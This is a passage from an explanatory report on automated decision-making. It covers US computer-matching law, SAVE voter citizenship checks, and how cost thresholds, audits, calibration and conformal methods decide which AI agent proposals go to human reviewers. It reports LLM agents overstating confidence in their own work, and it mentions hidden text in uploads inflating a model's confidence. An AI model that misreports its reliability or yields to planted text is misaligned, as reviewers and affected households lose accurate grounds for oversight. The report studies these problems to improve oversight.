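| Washington State law, in force since 2021 | A face match as the sole basis for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest | Other lawfully obtained evidence |
| Maryland law, 2024 | A face match as the sole basis for probable cause or identification | Independently obtained evidence |
| Detroit's settlement with Williams, 2024 | A face match, or a photo line-up that follows directly from one | Independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime |
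| EU AI Act, Article 14(5), for remote biometric identification | The system's identification | Separate confirmation by two competent people, with exceptions for policing and border control |

Detroit's rule deals most directly with what went wrong. The software picks the face that looks most like the thief's, and a witness who sees that face in a line-up may choose it for the same reason, so the line-up mostly repeats the software's match. The EU's requirement that two people verify a match helps against carelessness, but two people comparing the same pair of photos can both mistake a lookalike for the thief. A phone record that places the matched person elsewhere at the time of the theft would be independent evidence.

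### The American rule on computer matches

US law has had a rule on this since Congress' *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*. The Act covers computerised comparisons of records that agencies use to check eligibility for federal benefits or to recover money paid under them, as well as some comparisons of federal staff and payroll records. The current text, which the Department of Justice reproduces, is subsection (p) of 5 U.S.C. 552a. An agency may not suspend, end, reduce or finally deny a benefit because of a match, or take other adverse action, until it has done three things:

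1. It has independently verified the information.
2. It has sent the person a notice with its findings and an explanation that she may contest them.
3. It has waited for the programme's own response period to end, or for 30 days if the programme has none.

Verification here means that the agency has to investigate the specific facts behind the action and confirm, where relevant, the amount of the income or asset, whether the person actually had it for her own use, and when she had it. Robodebt's averaged incomes would have failed the last check.

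The order of the steps protects people who never answer. After the 30 days, the agency may act against someone who has not answered, but it relies on facts it has already confirmed.

*Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022), a report for Congress, quotes the House committee that dealt with a 1990 amendment. The committee wanted to prevent computers from automatically affecting people's rights, and said nobody should lose a benefit merely because a match had produced a "raw hit".

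The 1988 text required "an officer or employee" to do the verification, while the current text refers only to "the agency". An agency that gave this task to an AI agent could cite the newer wording, but the committee explicitly objected to decisions "without human involvement".

The 1990 amendment also lets an agency's Data Integrity Board, a committee of senior officials that oversees matching, waive independent verification. The information must be limited to a person's identity and the amount of federal benefits that the source agency pays her, and there must be "a high degree of confidence" that it is accurate. According to the Social Security Administration's *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997), part of its staff manual, three matches qualify: those with the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Railroad Retirement Board and the Office of Personnel Management. Unless a case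 needs more work, the system automatically posts the data, generates a notice and adjusts the benefit.

Automation is sensible here because each source reports its own payments. The Department of Veterans Affairs knows what it pays a widow, even if the amount is wrong. The standard for confidence is the weak point. Ortiz reports that the government proposed guidance in 1991 on what evidence would justify confidence, but never published a final version.

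The Act has large gaps. It leaves out many matches for tax administration, law enforcement and inspectors general. It also leaves out most matches within an agency's own records, so under the Social Security Administration's manual, the verification rule does not apply to the agency's own earnings file. The Act covers only the records of citizens and permanent residents. Ortiz adds that the Act does not apply when agencies match against data from companies. The Senate's original bill would have included companies, but the House removed them.

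A recent case in Mississippi shows the trouble that bought data can cause, although the Act does not govern state voter rolls either. The New Republic's *Mississippi Results Drag On Thanks to Sudden “Inactive Registrations”*, citing the news site Mississippi Today, reports that officials used unverified address data from the credit agency Experian. More than 230,000 registrations were inactive by the November 2026 election, and at least tens of thousands of people learned at the polls that they had to cast ballots that officials count only after checking them. The Democratic Senate candidate says that Experian had warned the state that the data was unreliable. Days before the election, the secretary of state's office refused a request to reinstate the voters because state law bars systematic changes to the roll so close to an election.

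The American law doesn't apply to the British energy supplier, but the supplier could follow the same three steps. If the broker's file suggests a high income, the supplier would confirm that the row describes this household, then ask an employer or benefit office how much income the household received and in which months. It would send a notice with the figures only after those checks, then wait 30 days before acting.

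### What the 2025 waiver removed

Do Not Pay is a US Treasury system that agencies use to screen people and companies before paying them. An August 2025 memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (Vought, 2025), set the terms for waiving part of the matching rules. The waiver runs from 10 September 2025 to 10 September 2029, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's notice, *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (2025).

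The waiver concerns subsection (o), which requires agencies to sign a detailed matching agreement, and leaves subsection (p) alone.

| Duty | Under the waiver |
|---|---|
| Matching agreement that a Data Integrity Board has approved, valid for at most 18 months before renewal | Ends; a data-sharing agreement with the Treasury replaces it |
| Cost-benefit analysis before the board approves the agreement | Ends with the agreement |
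| Copy of the agreement for Congress, and for anyone who asks | Ends with the agreement |
| Written statement of the legal authority, expected savings and known accuracy of the records | No longer compulsory content |
| Written procedures for verifying matches and keeping the data secure | Stays, in the data-sharing agreement |
| Report to OMB and Congress, and a public notice with 30 days for comment | Stays |
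| Independent verification, notice to the person and time to contest | Stays |

The waiver applies only to matches that check eligibility before a payment or award and support related recoveries. It covers spending such as grants, medical care and insurance claims, but not salaries or travel. Vought also requires yearly privacy training for the officials involved and tells agencies not to design their practices to avoid the Privacy Act.

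A person whom Do Not Pay flags by mistake therefore has the same rights as before, and her loss is mostly indirect. The old agreement had to include any assessments of the records' accuracy, and she or a journalist could request a copy. The minimum terms for the new agreement do not include such assessments, so outsiders may find it harder to notice that an agency is matching against an inaccurate database.

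### Citizenship checks on American voter rolls

SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) is a US government data-matching system for looking up immigration and citizenship status. It returns a result, and state and county officials decide what to do about it. SAVE is not an AI agent, but an agent that acted on such results would face the same errors.

The government created SAVE in 1986, mainly to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025, after an executive order by President Trump, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) linked it to Social Security records and let states upload whole voter rolls. According to a February 2026 investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, SAVE first checks a voter's Social Security record. If that record does not show the voter as a citizen, DHS searches other databases.

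Immigrants often get a Social Security number well before they become citizens, so the citizenship status recorded at that time may be out of date. DHS files have some of the most accurate information, but searching them requires a DHS number, which officials can't always find. When they can't, the system can link the voter only to the outdated Social Security record.

By September 2026, SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, about 0.04%, as potential noncitizens. The government gave these figures in its appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). A flag does not confirm that a voter is a noncitizen, and the groups challenging the system complained that the government had not released an error rate.

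#### Missouri and Texas

Missouri searched a database for about 6,000 voters whom officials already had some reason to doubt. In November 2025 the state sent its counties lists of the flagged voters and told clerks to temporarily block them from voting while it checked the findings. Clerks soon recognised neighbours and colleagues on the lists. In Boone County, the second person listed had registered at his naturalisation ceremony, with help from the clerk's staff.

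The state sent revised lists in January. St. Louis County's list shrank by 81%, from 691 people to 133, and Boone County's by 55%, from 74 to 33. Missouri did not explain the changes, but a federal official had told the state that DHS had gained access to passport data since its first search. Passport records can show a naturalisation that the Social Security record lacks.

Missouri's narrower search should have produced a higher share of correct flags than a search of the whole roll. It didn't, perhaps because the reasons for doubting people's citizenship also came from old records. If officials chose people whom an earlier record listed as noncitizens, they chose many naturalised citizens, for whom SAVE's data is weakest.

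Texas ran its whole roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724. The secretary of state sent the names to the counties without checking them. Her spokesperson said this was because the office is not an investigative agency. The state's Department of Public Safety sees proof of citizenship when people register to vote while getting a driving licence. Travis County obtained the department's data and found that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship.

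Denton County's figures show how uncertain an error rate can be. Of 84 flagged voters, 12 proved that they were citizens, and 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens but staff had registered them anyway. The county had no clear answer on the other 58, so the share of wrong flags was at least 12 / 84 ≈ 14% and could have been as high as 70 / 84 ≈ 83%. The county's elections administrator suspects that most of the 84 are citizens.

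In the journalists' survey, 97 Texas counties had found that just over 5% of the people flagged were citizens. Texas Public Radio reports that a later press release from the secretary of state put the statewide share at about 20%. That is about 545 people, or only 3 in every 100,000 registered voters, but they make up a fifth of the flags because so few noncitizens are on the roll. The share of wrong flags could be higher, since some of the people who never replied may also be citizens.

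#### The government's case and the treatment of flagged voters

Federal officials say SAVE gives states information but doesn't make the final decision. Brian Broderick, who leads the verification division at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, admits that SAVE can't always find the latest status of people born abroad, but says states must decide what to do when it fails to confirm citizenship. The government also argues that blocking the system makes ineligible voters harder to detect and weakens public confidence in elections. SAVE has found some people who should not have been registered, and Texas referred 117 of its flagged cases for investigation of possible illegal voting.

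Much of the harm from a wrong flag depended on what officials did while they waited for proof. *US* (2026), by Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group critical of SAVE, describes what officials did in Utah and North Carolina.

| State | While officials waited | If the voter did not reply |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri | The state told clerks to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote; the city of St. Louis did not | The state planned letters with 90 days to respond |
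| Texas | Voters had 30 days to send proof | Counties generally removed them, though some clerks chose not to |
| Utah | The state sent letters over the summer | More than 4,000 got ballots for federal races only |
| North Carolina | Nearly 1,400 voters got letters two days before early voting, and citizens could still vote | The elections board was still resolving the cases |

North Carolina's default was the safest for citizens, although a letter that arrives so late may still discourage people from voting. The default also leaves actual noncitizens on the roll for longer. Checking state licence records before sending any letters would have reduced both risks.

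#### The court cases

In June 2026 Sparkle Sooknanan, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., blocked the expanded system. She found that the way it combined and disclosed personal data violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. An appeals panel voted two to one against suspending her order.

On 25 September the Supreme Court suspended the order while the case continues, with the three liberal justices dissenting. Federal law bans systematic removals from voter rolls within 90 days of a federal election but permits inquiries about individuals, and the majority reasoned that the order was preventing those inquiries. Reichmann reports in *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* that the majority also thought the government would probably win, because of a 1996 statute on DHS's access to information. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson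 objected that the majority had ignored the harm to lawful voters. The stay allows the system to operate for now, but does not settle how accurate it is or whether it is lawful.

Courts later ruled against related federal projects. Joffe-Block (2026), in *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue*, reports that in October a judge struck down the Justice Department's own project of collecting state voter rolls and comparing them with federal databases. Talking Points Memo's *Federal Judge Finally Invalidates DOJ’s Nationwide Voter Roll Crusade* (2026) identifies the judge as Sooknanan. The department has appealed. The night before the November election, another judge held that no statute authorizes federal departments to distribute lists of supposed noncitizens to election officials.

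One such list named about 20,000 "likely" noncitizens in California. The Justice Department said that DHS had compared a public copy of the voter roll with government records and information from LexisNexis, a commercial research service. The Justice Department sued to make officials set those people's ballots aside unless they proved their citizenship. Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump loses appeals over California ballots, Homeland Security operations* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to order this on 30 October, citing concerns about the list's origin and the risk of disenfranchising voters. One judge dissented, arguing that the Justice Department sought only limited help in enforcing California's own ban on noncitizen voting. The Supreme Court declined to step in, and the Justice Department dropped the suit in early November.

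In a smaller case in Arizona, the Maricopa County recorder used SAVE to identify 60 potential noncitizens on the voter roll. County Attorney Rachel Mitchell then examined cases individually and determined that eight were noncitizens whom a state licensing error had added to the roll, according to KJZZ's *Maricopa County attorney won’t charge 8 noncitizens who voted after MVD glitch* (2026). All eight had voted. Mitchell found no evidence that most of them had tried to register, and one had written on the registration form that they were not a citizen. She decided not to charge any of them.

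## Setting the threshold for human review

Maricopa County had 60 flagged voters, few enough for its attorney to examine cases one by one. The energy supplier's agent proposes 200 withdrawals a day. Some are supported by an employer's confirmation of the household's income, others by a payslip that passed every automatic check but may still be misleading. The supplier needs a review threshold to decide which cases go to a person, and it can derive one from the costs of mistakes and reviews.

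### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow studied this choice for machines that read printed characters, which could either guess at an unclear letter or reject it. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate the rule he published that year: reject whenever the probability of error is above a limit, which depends on the relative costs of errors and rejections. If an error costs *C* and a rejection costs *r*, a guess that has a probability *q* of being wrong costs *qC* on average. Rejecting it is cheaper when

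*q* > *r* / *C*.

Suppose a review costs the supplier £40 and a wrongful withdrawal does £2,000 worth of harm (both figures are invented). The limit is then 40 / 2,000 = 2%. The supplier doesn't need to know *q* exactly because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the rule depends only on whether the probability is above or below the limit. A case with a 5% chance of error therefore gets the same treatment as one with 15%.

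Chow's rule assigns the same fixed penalty to every rejection and treats a case as resolved once it reaches a person. But the supplier's reviewers will miss some errors, and the supplier can also use independent verification, which is more expensive.

### Automate, review or verify

Let *d* be the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *v* the cost of verifying a case independently. For simplicity, we assume that verification is always right. If *d* is 0.8 and *v* is £150, the expected costs per case are as follows.

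| Option | Expected cost | If *q* = 1% | If *q* = 10% | If *q* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate | *qC* | £20 | £200 | £800 |
| Review | *r* + *q*(1 − *d*)*C* | £44 | £80 | £200 |
| Verify | *v* | £150 | £150 | £150 |

The second term in the cost of review is for the errors that reviewers miss. Review is cheaper than automation when *r* + *q*(1 − *d*)*C* < *qC*, which simplifies to

*q* > *r* / (*dC*) = 40 / (0.8 × 2,000) = 2.5%.

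Verification is cheaper than review when *v* < *r* + *q*(1 − *d*)*C*, or

*q* > (*v* − *r*) / ((1 − *d*)*C*) = 110 / (0.2 × 2,000) = 27.5%.

The supplier should therefore automate a withdrawal if the chance of error is below 2.5%, send it to a reviewer between 2.5% and 27.5%, and verify it above that. If reviewers caught every error, the first threshold would fall to Chow's 2%, and verification would never be worth its higher price.

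These calculations also assume that reviewers never stop a correct withdrawal. If they wrongly stopped 5% of correct withdrawals, and each mistake cost the supplier £300 in discounts it did not owe, review would become worthwhile only at about 3.4%.

### Why weak reviewers narrow the band from both sides

If reviewers catch only 40% of errors, the supplier should automate below 5%, review from 5% to about 9.2%, and verify above that. This narrows the review band from 25 percentage points to about four.

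At the lower end, a review still costs £40 but prevents half as many errors, so the chance of error must be twice as high before a review pays for itself. At the upper end, the supplier often pays for the error as well as the review, so it is better off going straight to the employer.

The two thresholds meet when *d* = *r* / *v*, which is about 27% in this case. If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors than that, review is never the cheapest option, and the supplier should automate below *v* / *C* = 7.5% and verify everything else.

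Careless reviewers seem to justify more automation. When reviewers are weak, a case with a 4% chance of error is automated, because automating it costs £80 and a weak review costs £88. But a good review would cost £56, so the supplier could spend up to £24 more per review on better evidence or more time before automation became cheaper. The supplier has to measure *d* among its own reviewers to know which situation it is in.

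### Costs that money states badly

The result depends heavily on *C*, the hardest figure to estimate. *C* has to include the harm to the household as well as the supplier's own loss from a mistake. If the supplier counted only its own loss, perhaps £100 for a refund and some phone calls, the first threshold would be 50%. The supplier would then automate withdrawals that were nearly as likely to be wrong as right, and customers would bear the rest of the loss.

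That harm varies between households. A value of £2,000 may be too high for a family that can manage with an extra jumper, but it is far too low for someone on a home dialysis machine. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a form of Chow's rule in which the rejection cost differs from case to case, and the supplier could vary *C* in the same way if it knew who was at risk. It usually doesn't, so it should set *C*, like the impact tier, to suit the most vulnerable. With *C* at £20,000, the supplier would automate only below 0.25% and verify everything above 2.75%.

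Some organisations will refuse to put a monetary value on the harm of a cold winter. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes an alternative for cases where errors and rejections are hard to express in the same units. The organisation sets a maximum error rate for the decisions it automates, then automates as many as it can within that limit. The paper proves that the best strategy is again a threshold on the risk of each case. But a strict limit still implies a monetary value for the harm. An organisation that reviews every case with an error probability above 0.1%, at £40 a review and with *d* at 0.8, is valuing the harm of a wrongful withdrawal at £50,000. That figure is worth showing to whoever approves the limit.

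Legal duties apply whatever the formula's result. The American rule on computer matches generally requires verification even if only one match in 1,000 is wrong. In Britain, if 5% of customers use their right to human intervention, 200 automated withdrawals a day still give reviewers ten cases a day. The supplier should therefore apply the legal rules first and use the formula only where those rules allow a choice.

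### Estimating the chance of error from audited cases

*q* is the probability that the withdrawal is wrong, not the probability that the software misread a document. In the bakery customer's case, the software could correctly read £1,900 from her payslip with 99% confidence, and the withdrawal could still be a mistake. The most direct way to estimate *q* is to independently verify a random sample of past proposals and find the share that were wrong.

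The supplier should measure error rates separately for each data source and type of case. Payslips from people with steady jobs will have a different error rate from those of seasonal workers, as will pay figures sent directly by employers compared with photographed payslips. The sample has to be random rather than drawn from complaints, because a customer who is ill or can't read the letter may never complain.

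If a group's true error rate is *p*, the probability that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a *p* of 2.5% and 119 cases, that is

0.975¹¹⁹ ≈ 4.9%.

If the supplier audits 119 cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.5%. Lower thresholds require far more audits. The table shows how many, assuming a *d* of 0.8 and £150 per audit.

| Harm from one mistake (*C*) | Automate only below | Audits needed, with no errors found | Cost of the audits |
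|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 2.5% | 119 | £17,850 |
| £20,000 | 0.25% | 1,197 | £179,550 |
| £50,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 | £449,250 |

A single error in the sample raises the first requirement from 119 audits to 188. Testing many groups also raises it, because each test at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of passing a group that should fail. To keep the chance of wrongly passing any of ten groups to at most 5%, the supplier needs 210 error-free audits in each group.

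Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, applies similar arithmetic to banks, which often learn whether a payment was fraudulent only weeks later. Deng proves that no number of past audits can establish an upper limit on today's error rate unless the bank also assumes a limit on how fast that rate changes. The method therefore adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. If the supplier assumes that its error rate could increase by 0.1 percentage points a month and its audits are six months old on average, it needs 157 clean audits to show a past rate below 1.9% and so claim a rate below 2.5% today. Past data can inform the assumed rate of change but can't prove it, so someone has to choose it and take responsibility for it.

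### Calibrated scores

An audit gives one error rate for a whole group, but some cases in the group will be riskier than others. A confidence score can help identify them. Scores are calibrated if they match actual accuracy, so that, for example, 97% of the cases with a score of 97% are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy.

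Confidence scores need to distinguish right answers from wrong ones as well as be calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but right and wrong answers get the same score. If 3% of the supplier's proposed withdrawals were wrong and every proposal had a score of 97%, a review threshold set at a 2.5% chance of error would send them all to review.

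The supplier therefore also needs a score that ranks cases well. The common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. With enough audited cases, the supplier can fit a curve that turns each raw score into the accuracy observed at that score. If cases with a stated confidence of 95% are wrong one time in ten, the curve changes 95% to 90%. Recalibration keeps the cases in the same order, so it can't improve a score that ranks them badly.

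### How well language models know when they are wrong

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models and six sets of questions. In one set, the models guessed how old a person would be at death and estimated the probability that the guess was off by no more than a given number of years. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and the same models then estimated whether each solution worked.

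| Task | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| All question sets, 11 models (Michael and colleagues) | 88% | 79% |
| Age at death, within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Age at death, within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| Programming, GPT-5.2-Codex (Kaddour and colleagues) | 73% | 35% |
| Programming, Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Programming, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Reading most payslips is easier than solving a programming task, so an agent that reads them may even be underconfident, and the supplier would pay for some unnecessary reviews. The agent would then be overconfident mainly on difficult cases, such as irregular income or a poor scan, which most need a reviewer.

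The agents also ranked their own work badly. When they assessed finished solutions, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58. It was slightly higher (0.53 to 0.64) when they estimated their chances of success before seeing a solution, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution raised their confidence. With only 100 tasks, that difference could be due to chance. Telling the assessor to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the scores of good and bad solutions about equally. Rescaling that model's original scores against known outcomes nearly eliminated the calibration error but could not improve the ranking.

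Newer or more capable models don't necessarily give more reliable confidence estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models scored worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, among Google's most recent models in the test, at 0.367. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the top two models' Brier scores are the same to three decimal places, so this comparison shows little.

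The ranking can be moderately good even on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry, then attempted 87 of them, and its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714. A ranking of this quality would help the supplier decide which cases to review first, but it is a weak basis for letting any of them skip review.

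Rounding causes a more practical problem. In the questions about age at death, 91.4% of the confidence figures from models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%, as were 61.1% of those from reasoning models. The supplier's threshold of 2.5% corresponds to a confidence of 97.5%, so a model that rounds to the nearest 5% can meet it only by reporting 100%.

A model's internal workings may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it tested, and that signal is almost unrelated to their stated confidence. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't use the signal because it doesn't have access to the model's internal workings.

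The supplier can more easily use evidence from outside the model. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) combines several signals to score each field that software extracts from a document. The best predictor of a correct reading was how clearly the text-recognition software could read the relevant part of the page. With the most doubtful 20% of fields set aside, 99.1% of the rest were correct, against a reported base rate of 73.3%. The size of the improvement is unclear because these figures can't describe the same set of readings: 99.1% of 80% is 79.3% of the total, which is more than the base rate. The risk of a misreading also grows with the number of fields a withdrawal depends on, and with five it could still be above the 2.5% threshold.

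### Guarantees for the cases that skip review

Conformal prediction turns a score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works when there are two possible answers, such as "over the income limit" and "not over". The software tries each answer and measures how unusual the case would look with that answer. It keeps the answer if more than a share ε of the cases seen so far, counting this one, look at least as unusual. In the long run, it rejects the true answer in a share ε of cases.

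The result can contain one answer, both or neither. The supplier would automate only the cases with one answer. A case with both is ambiguous, such as a self-employed customer whose income is close to £20,000. A case with neither is unlike anything in the earlier data, perhaps because the payslip has an unfamiliar layout. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between ambiguity and novelty in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. They note that a separate filter can catch novel cases before the main model runs, while catching ambiguous ones normally requires the model's output. The supplier's gate could therefore stop an unfamiliar payslip without relying on the agent.

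It is easy to misread ε as the error rate of the automated cases. A result with both answers is always right, and one with no answer is always wrong, so the error rate among cases with a single answer is

(ε − share with no answer) / share with one answer.

If ε is 2%, every case has at least one answer, and 40% of cases have exactly one, then 5% of the automated decisions are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues add that the guarantee needs a further correction when an organisation calibrates the method once on a fixed sample, as the supplier probably would.

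*CRC-Router* (2026), a method for medical AI, limits the probability that a finding is both accepted and wrong. If the system accepts only a fifth of findings, a 1% limit on that probability allows 5% of the accepted findings to be wrong. The supplier therefore needs a limit on the error rate among accepted cases. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) provides one for fields in financial documents such as invoices, by testing possible cut-offs on documents set aside for the purpose. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) provides one for automatic judgements of whether an agent completed its task.

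All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration. Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. A new payslip format breaks that condition, and so does a forger who learns which documents get through.

*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) shows how such guarantees can fail on ordinary documents. Gurram used Claude Sonnet 5 to extract 13,859 fields from 800 receipts, 49% of them correctly, and aimed to keep the error rate among accepted fields at or below 10%. In an earlier test on about half of the fields, he developed the score for accepting fields and chose its cut-off on the same data. The system accepted 41.6% of fields, but 12.7% of those were wrong. When he used separate data for the two steps, it accepted 26.6%, of which 9.2% were wrong.

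Even then, the 10% target held only on average. When Gurram repeatedly split the receipts at random into calibration and test sets, using the full set of fields, the error rate exceeded the target in 47.5% of the splits. One reason is that software that misreads one field on a crumpled receipt probably misreads others too, so the sample contained only about half as much information as its size suggested. Under a guarantee that treated each receipt as a single observation, only 6% of fields were accepted. This is a single-author study of a difficult dataset, but the supplier could have the same problem if many of its 119 audited payslips came from one employer.

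### Why one cut-off does not suit every source

Suppose the supplier audits 1,000 proposed withdrawals. In 900 of them, the income figure came directly from an employer, and nine of those withdrawals (1%) are wrong. In the other 100, the figure came from a photographed payslip, and 12 (12%) are wrong. The overall error rate is 2.1%, below the 2.5% threshold, so if the supplier applied the threshold only to the overall rate, it could automate every withdrawal.

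That would cost 21 × £2,000 = £42,000. Automating the first group and reviewing the second would cost about £26,800: £18,000 for the nine errors, £4,000 for the reviews and about £4,800 for errors that reviewers miss. The customers with photographed payslips could also reasonably object to the single rate, because the supplier would be using other people's reliable records to excuse a 12% error rate in their cases.

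A cut-off on the model's confidence doesn't solve this, because the two figures differ in their source, and the model can be equally confident that it has read both correctly. Hidden text in an upload could also raise the model's confidence without changing the error rate that auditors found for uploads.

A single cut-off can also treat groups unequally. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) finds that dropping low-confidence predictions raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups. Even where every group benefited, groups that already had high accuracy tended to gain most. The supplier should therefore check the error rates of its automated cases separately for groups such as people with irregular work.

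The evidence for dividing cases by source is less clear than the example suggests. Gurram grouped fields by how well the software could locate each value in the document. On receipts, this let the system safely accept more fields than a single cut-off did with Claude Sonnet 5, but not with two other models. The single cut-off did better on two sets of easier-to-read documents. Each extra group also needs its own audits. The supplier should probably start with a few groups that differ clearly in trust, such as employer confirmations and uploads, and use the score for finer differences.

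Different actions also need different thresholds. Wrongly renewing a discount might cost the supplier £300, so review would pay for itself only if the chance of error exceeded 40 / (0.8 × 300) ≈ 17%. There is also a statistical reason for using more than one threshold. Chow assumed the probabilities were fully known, which *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes is seldom true in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that his single threshold is not optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the different answers a system can give.

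### Sending cases to the reviewers who can help

So far, *d* has been one number, but reviewers are better at catching some errors than others. Suppose two proposals each have a 10% chance of being wrong. In one, the likely problem is back pay, which reviewers spot 90% of the time. In the other, it is a good forgery, which they spot 10% of the time.

| Option | Possible back pay | Possible forgery |
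|---|---|---|
| Automate | £200 | £200 |
| Review | £60 | £220 |
| Verify | £150 | £150 |

The first proposal should go to a reviewer, while the second should go straight to verification.

Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, tries to find such differences automatically. The system learns from past cases that include both the right answer and the human decision, and passes a new case to a person when the person is likely to do better. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most research in this area involves one model and one human, with the rule for deferring learned in advance from recorded decisions. The supplier would first have to collect such records, including cases where reviewers were wrong. Until then, a simple table of catch rates for each type of error would provide much of the benefit.

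### When reviewers have too many cases

The formula may send more cases to review than the staff can handle. One solution is to limit the share of cases that a machine may decline to decide, an approach that *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces to another paper by Chow, from 1957. The organisation reviews the riskiest cases up to that limit and automates the others.

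The limit on cases sent for review has to reflect how many staff can handle in a day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a maximum number of cases for each reviewer in each period, because balancing the workload over a month can still leave too many cases on some days. If the supplier's staff can review 60 cases a day and 140 arrive on a Monday, they can't review them all that day, even if the daily average is 55.

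The cost of a review also depends on how long the case waits in the queue, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out. In the meantime, the supplier keeps paying a discount that it probably doesn't owe. If a month's wait costs £25, the chance of error above which review costs less than automation rises from 2.5% to 4%. The supplier could save money by automating cases with a 3% chance of error, but only because it has too few reviewers.

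For withdrawals, the supplier shouldn't accept that result. It decides how many accounts the agent checks each day, so it can slow the agent down until the queue clears. It could also hire more reviewers, because every case between 2.5% and 4% would be worth reviewing at the normal £40 if someone had time. A bank that screens incoming payments has less control over its workload and may have to rank cases by *qdC* − *r*, the expected saving from a review. It can hold the payments that nobody has reviewed yet.

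Audits and case reviews need the same staff. Deng simulated this trade-off with three public sets of financial-crime data, assuming that error rates stayed constant. His method automated 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases, while people still had to look at 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1%. Each pair adds up to more than 100% because people also audited some of the automated cases. Doing few audits delayed automation because evidence took longer to gather, while doing very many eventually increased the workload. If the supplier has staff for ten audits a day, a new data source needs at least 12 working days of full review before the agent may withdraw any discount on its own.

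## Making human review able to catch errors

The supplier's review thresholds depend on the share of errors that its reviewers catch, and that share depends largely on what the reviewers see. In the bakery customer's case, the agent could send a reviewer one line: "Household income £22,800, limit £20,000, recommend withdrawal." The comparison is correct, but the line leaves out the back pay. The reviewer would see the same line for a customer who really does earn £1,900 every month, so she couldn't tell the two cases apart.

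A reviewer who can't tell wrong proposals from right ones will refuse the same share of each. If 5% of proposals are wrong and she refuses one in ten at random, 5% of those she approves are still wrong. With the payslip in front of her, she might stop 80% of the wrong proposals and 5% of the right ones (these figures are invented). The share of errors among her approvals would then be

0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 1.1%.

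### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer needs to see an image of the payslip and its provenance record, as well as the figures software extracted from the payslip. The broker's estimate comes with no original to compare it with, so human review can't catch errors in it.

ICO's *Human review* covers most of the other requirements. It tells organisations to give reviewers proper training, a manageable caseload and enough time, and to make sure they are suitably qualified and independent. A reviewer with six hours a day for casework can spend 12 minutes on each of 30 cases. If she has to clear 120 cases, she has three minutes for each, which is hardly enough to open the payslip and add up the year's pay. A competent reviewer for this job knows how to read a payslip and how the scheme treats irregular earnings.

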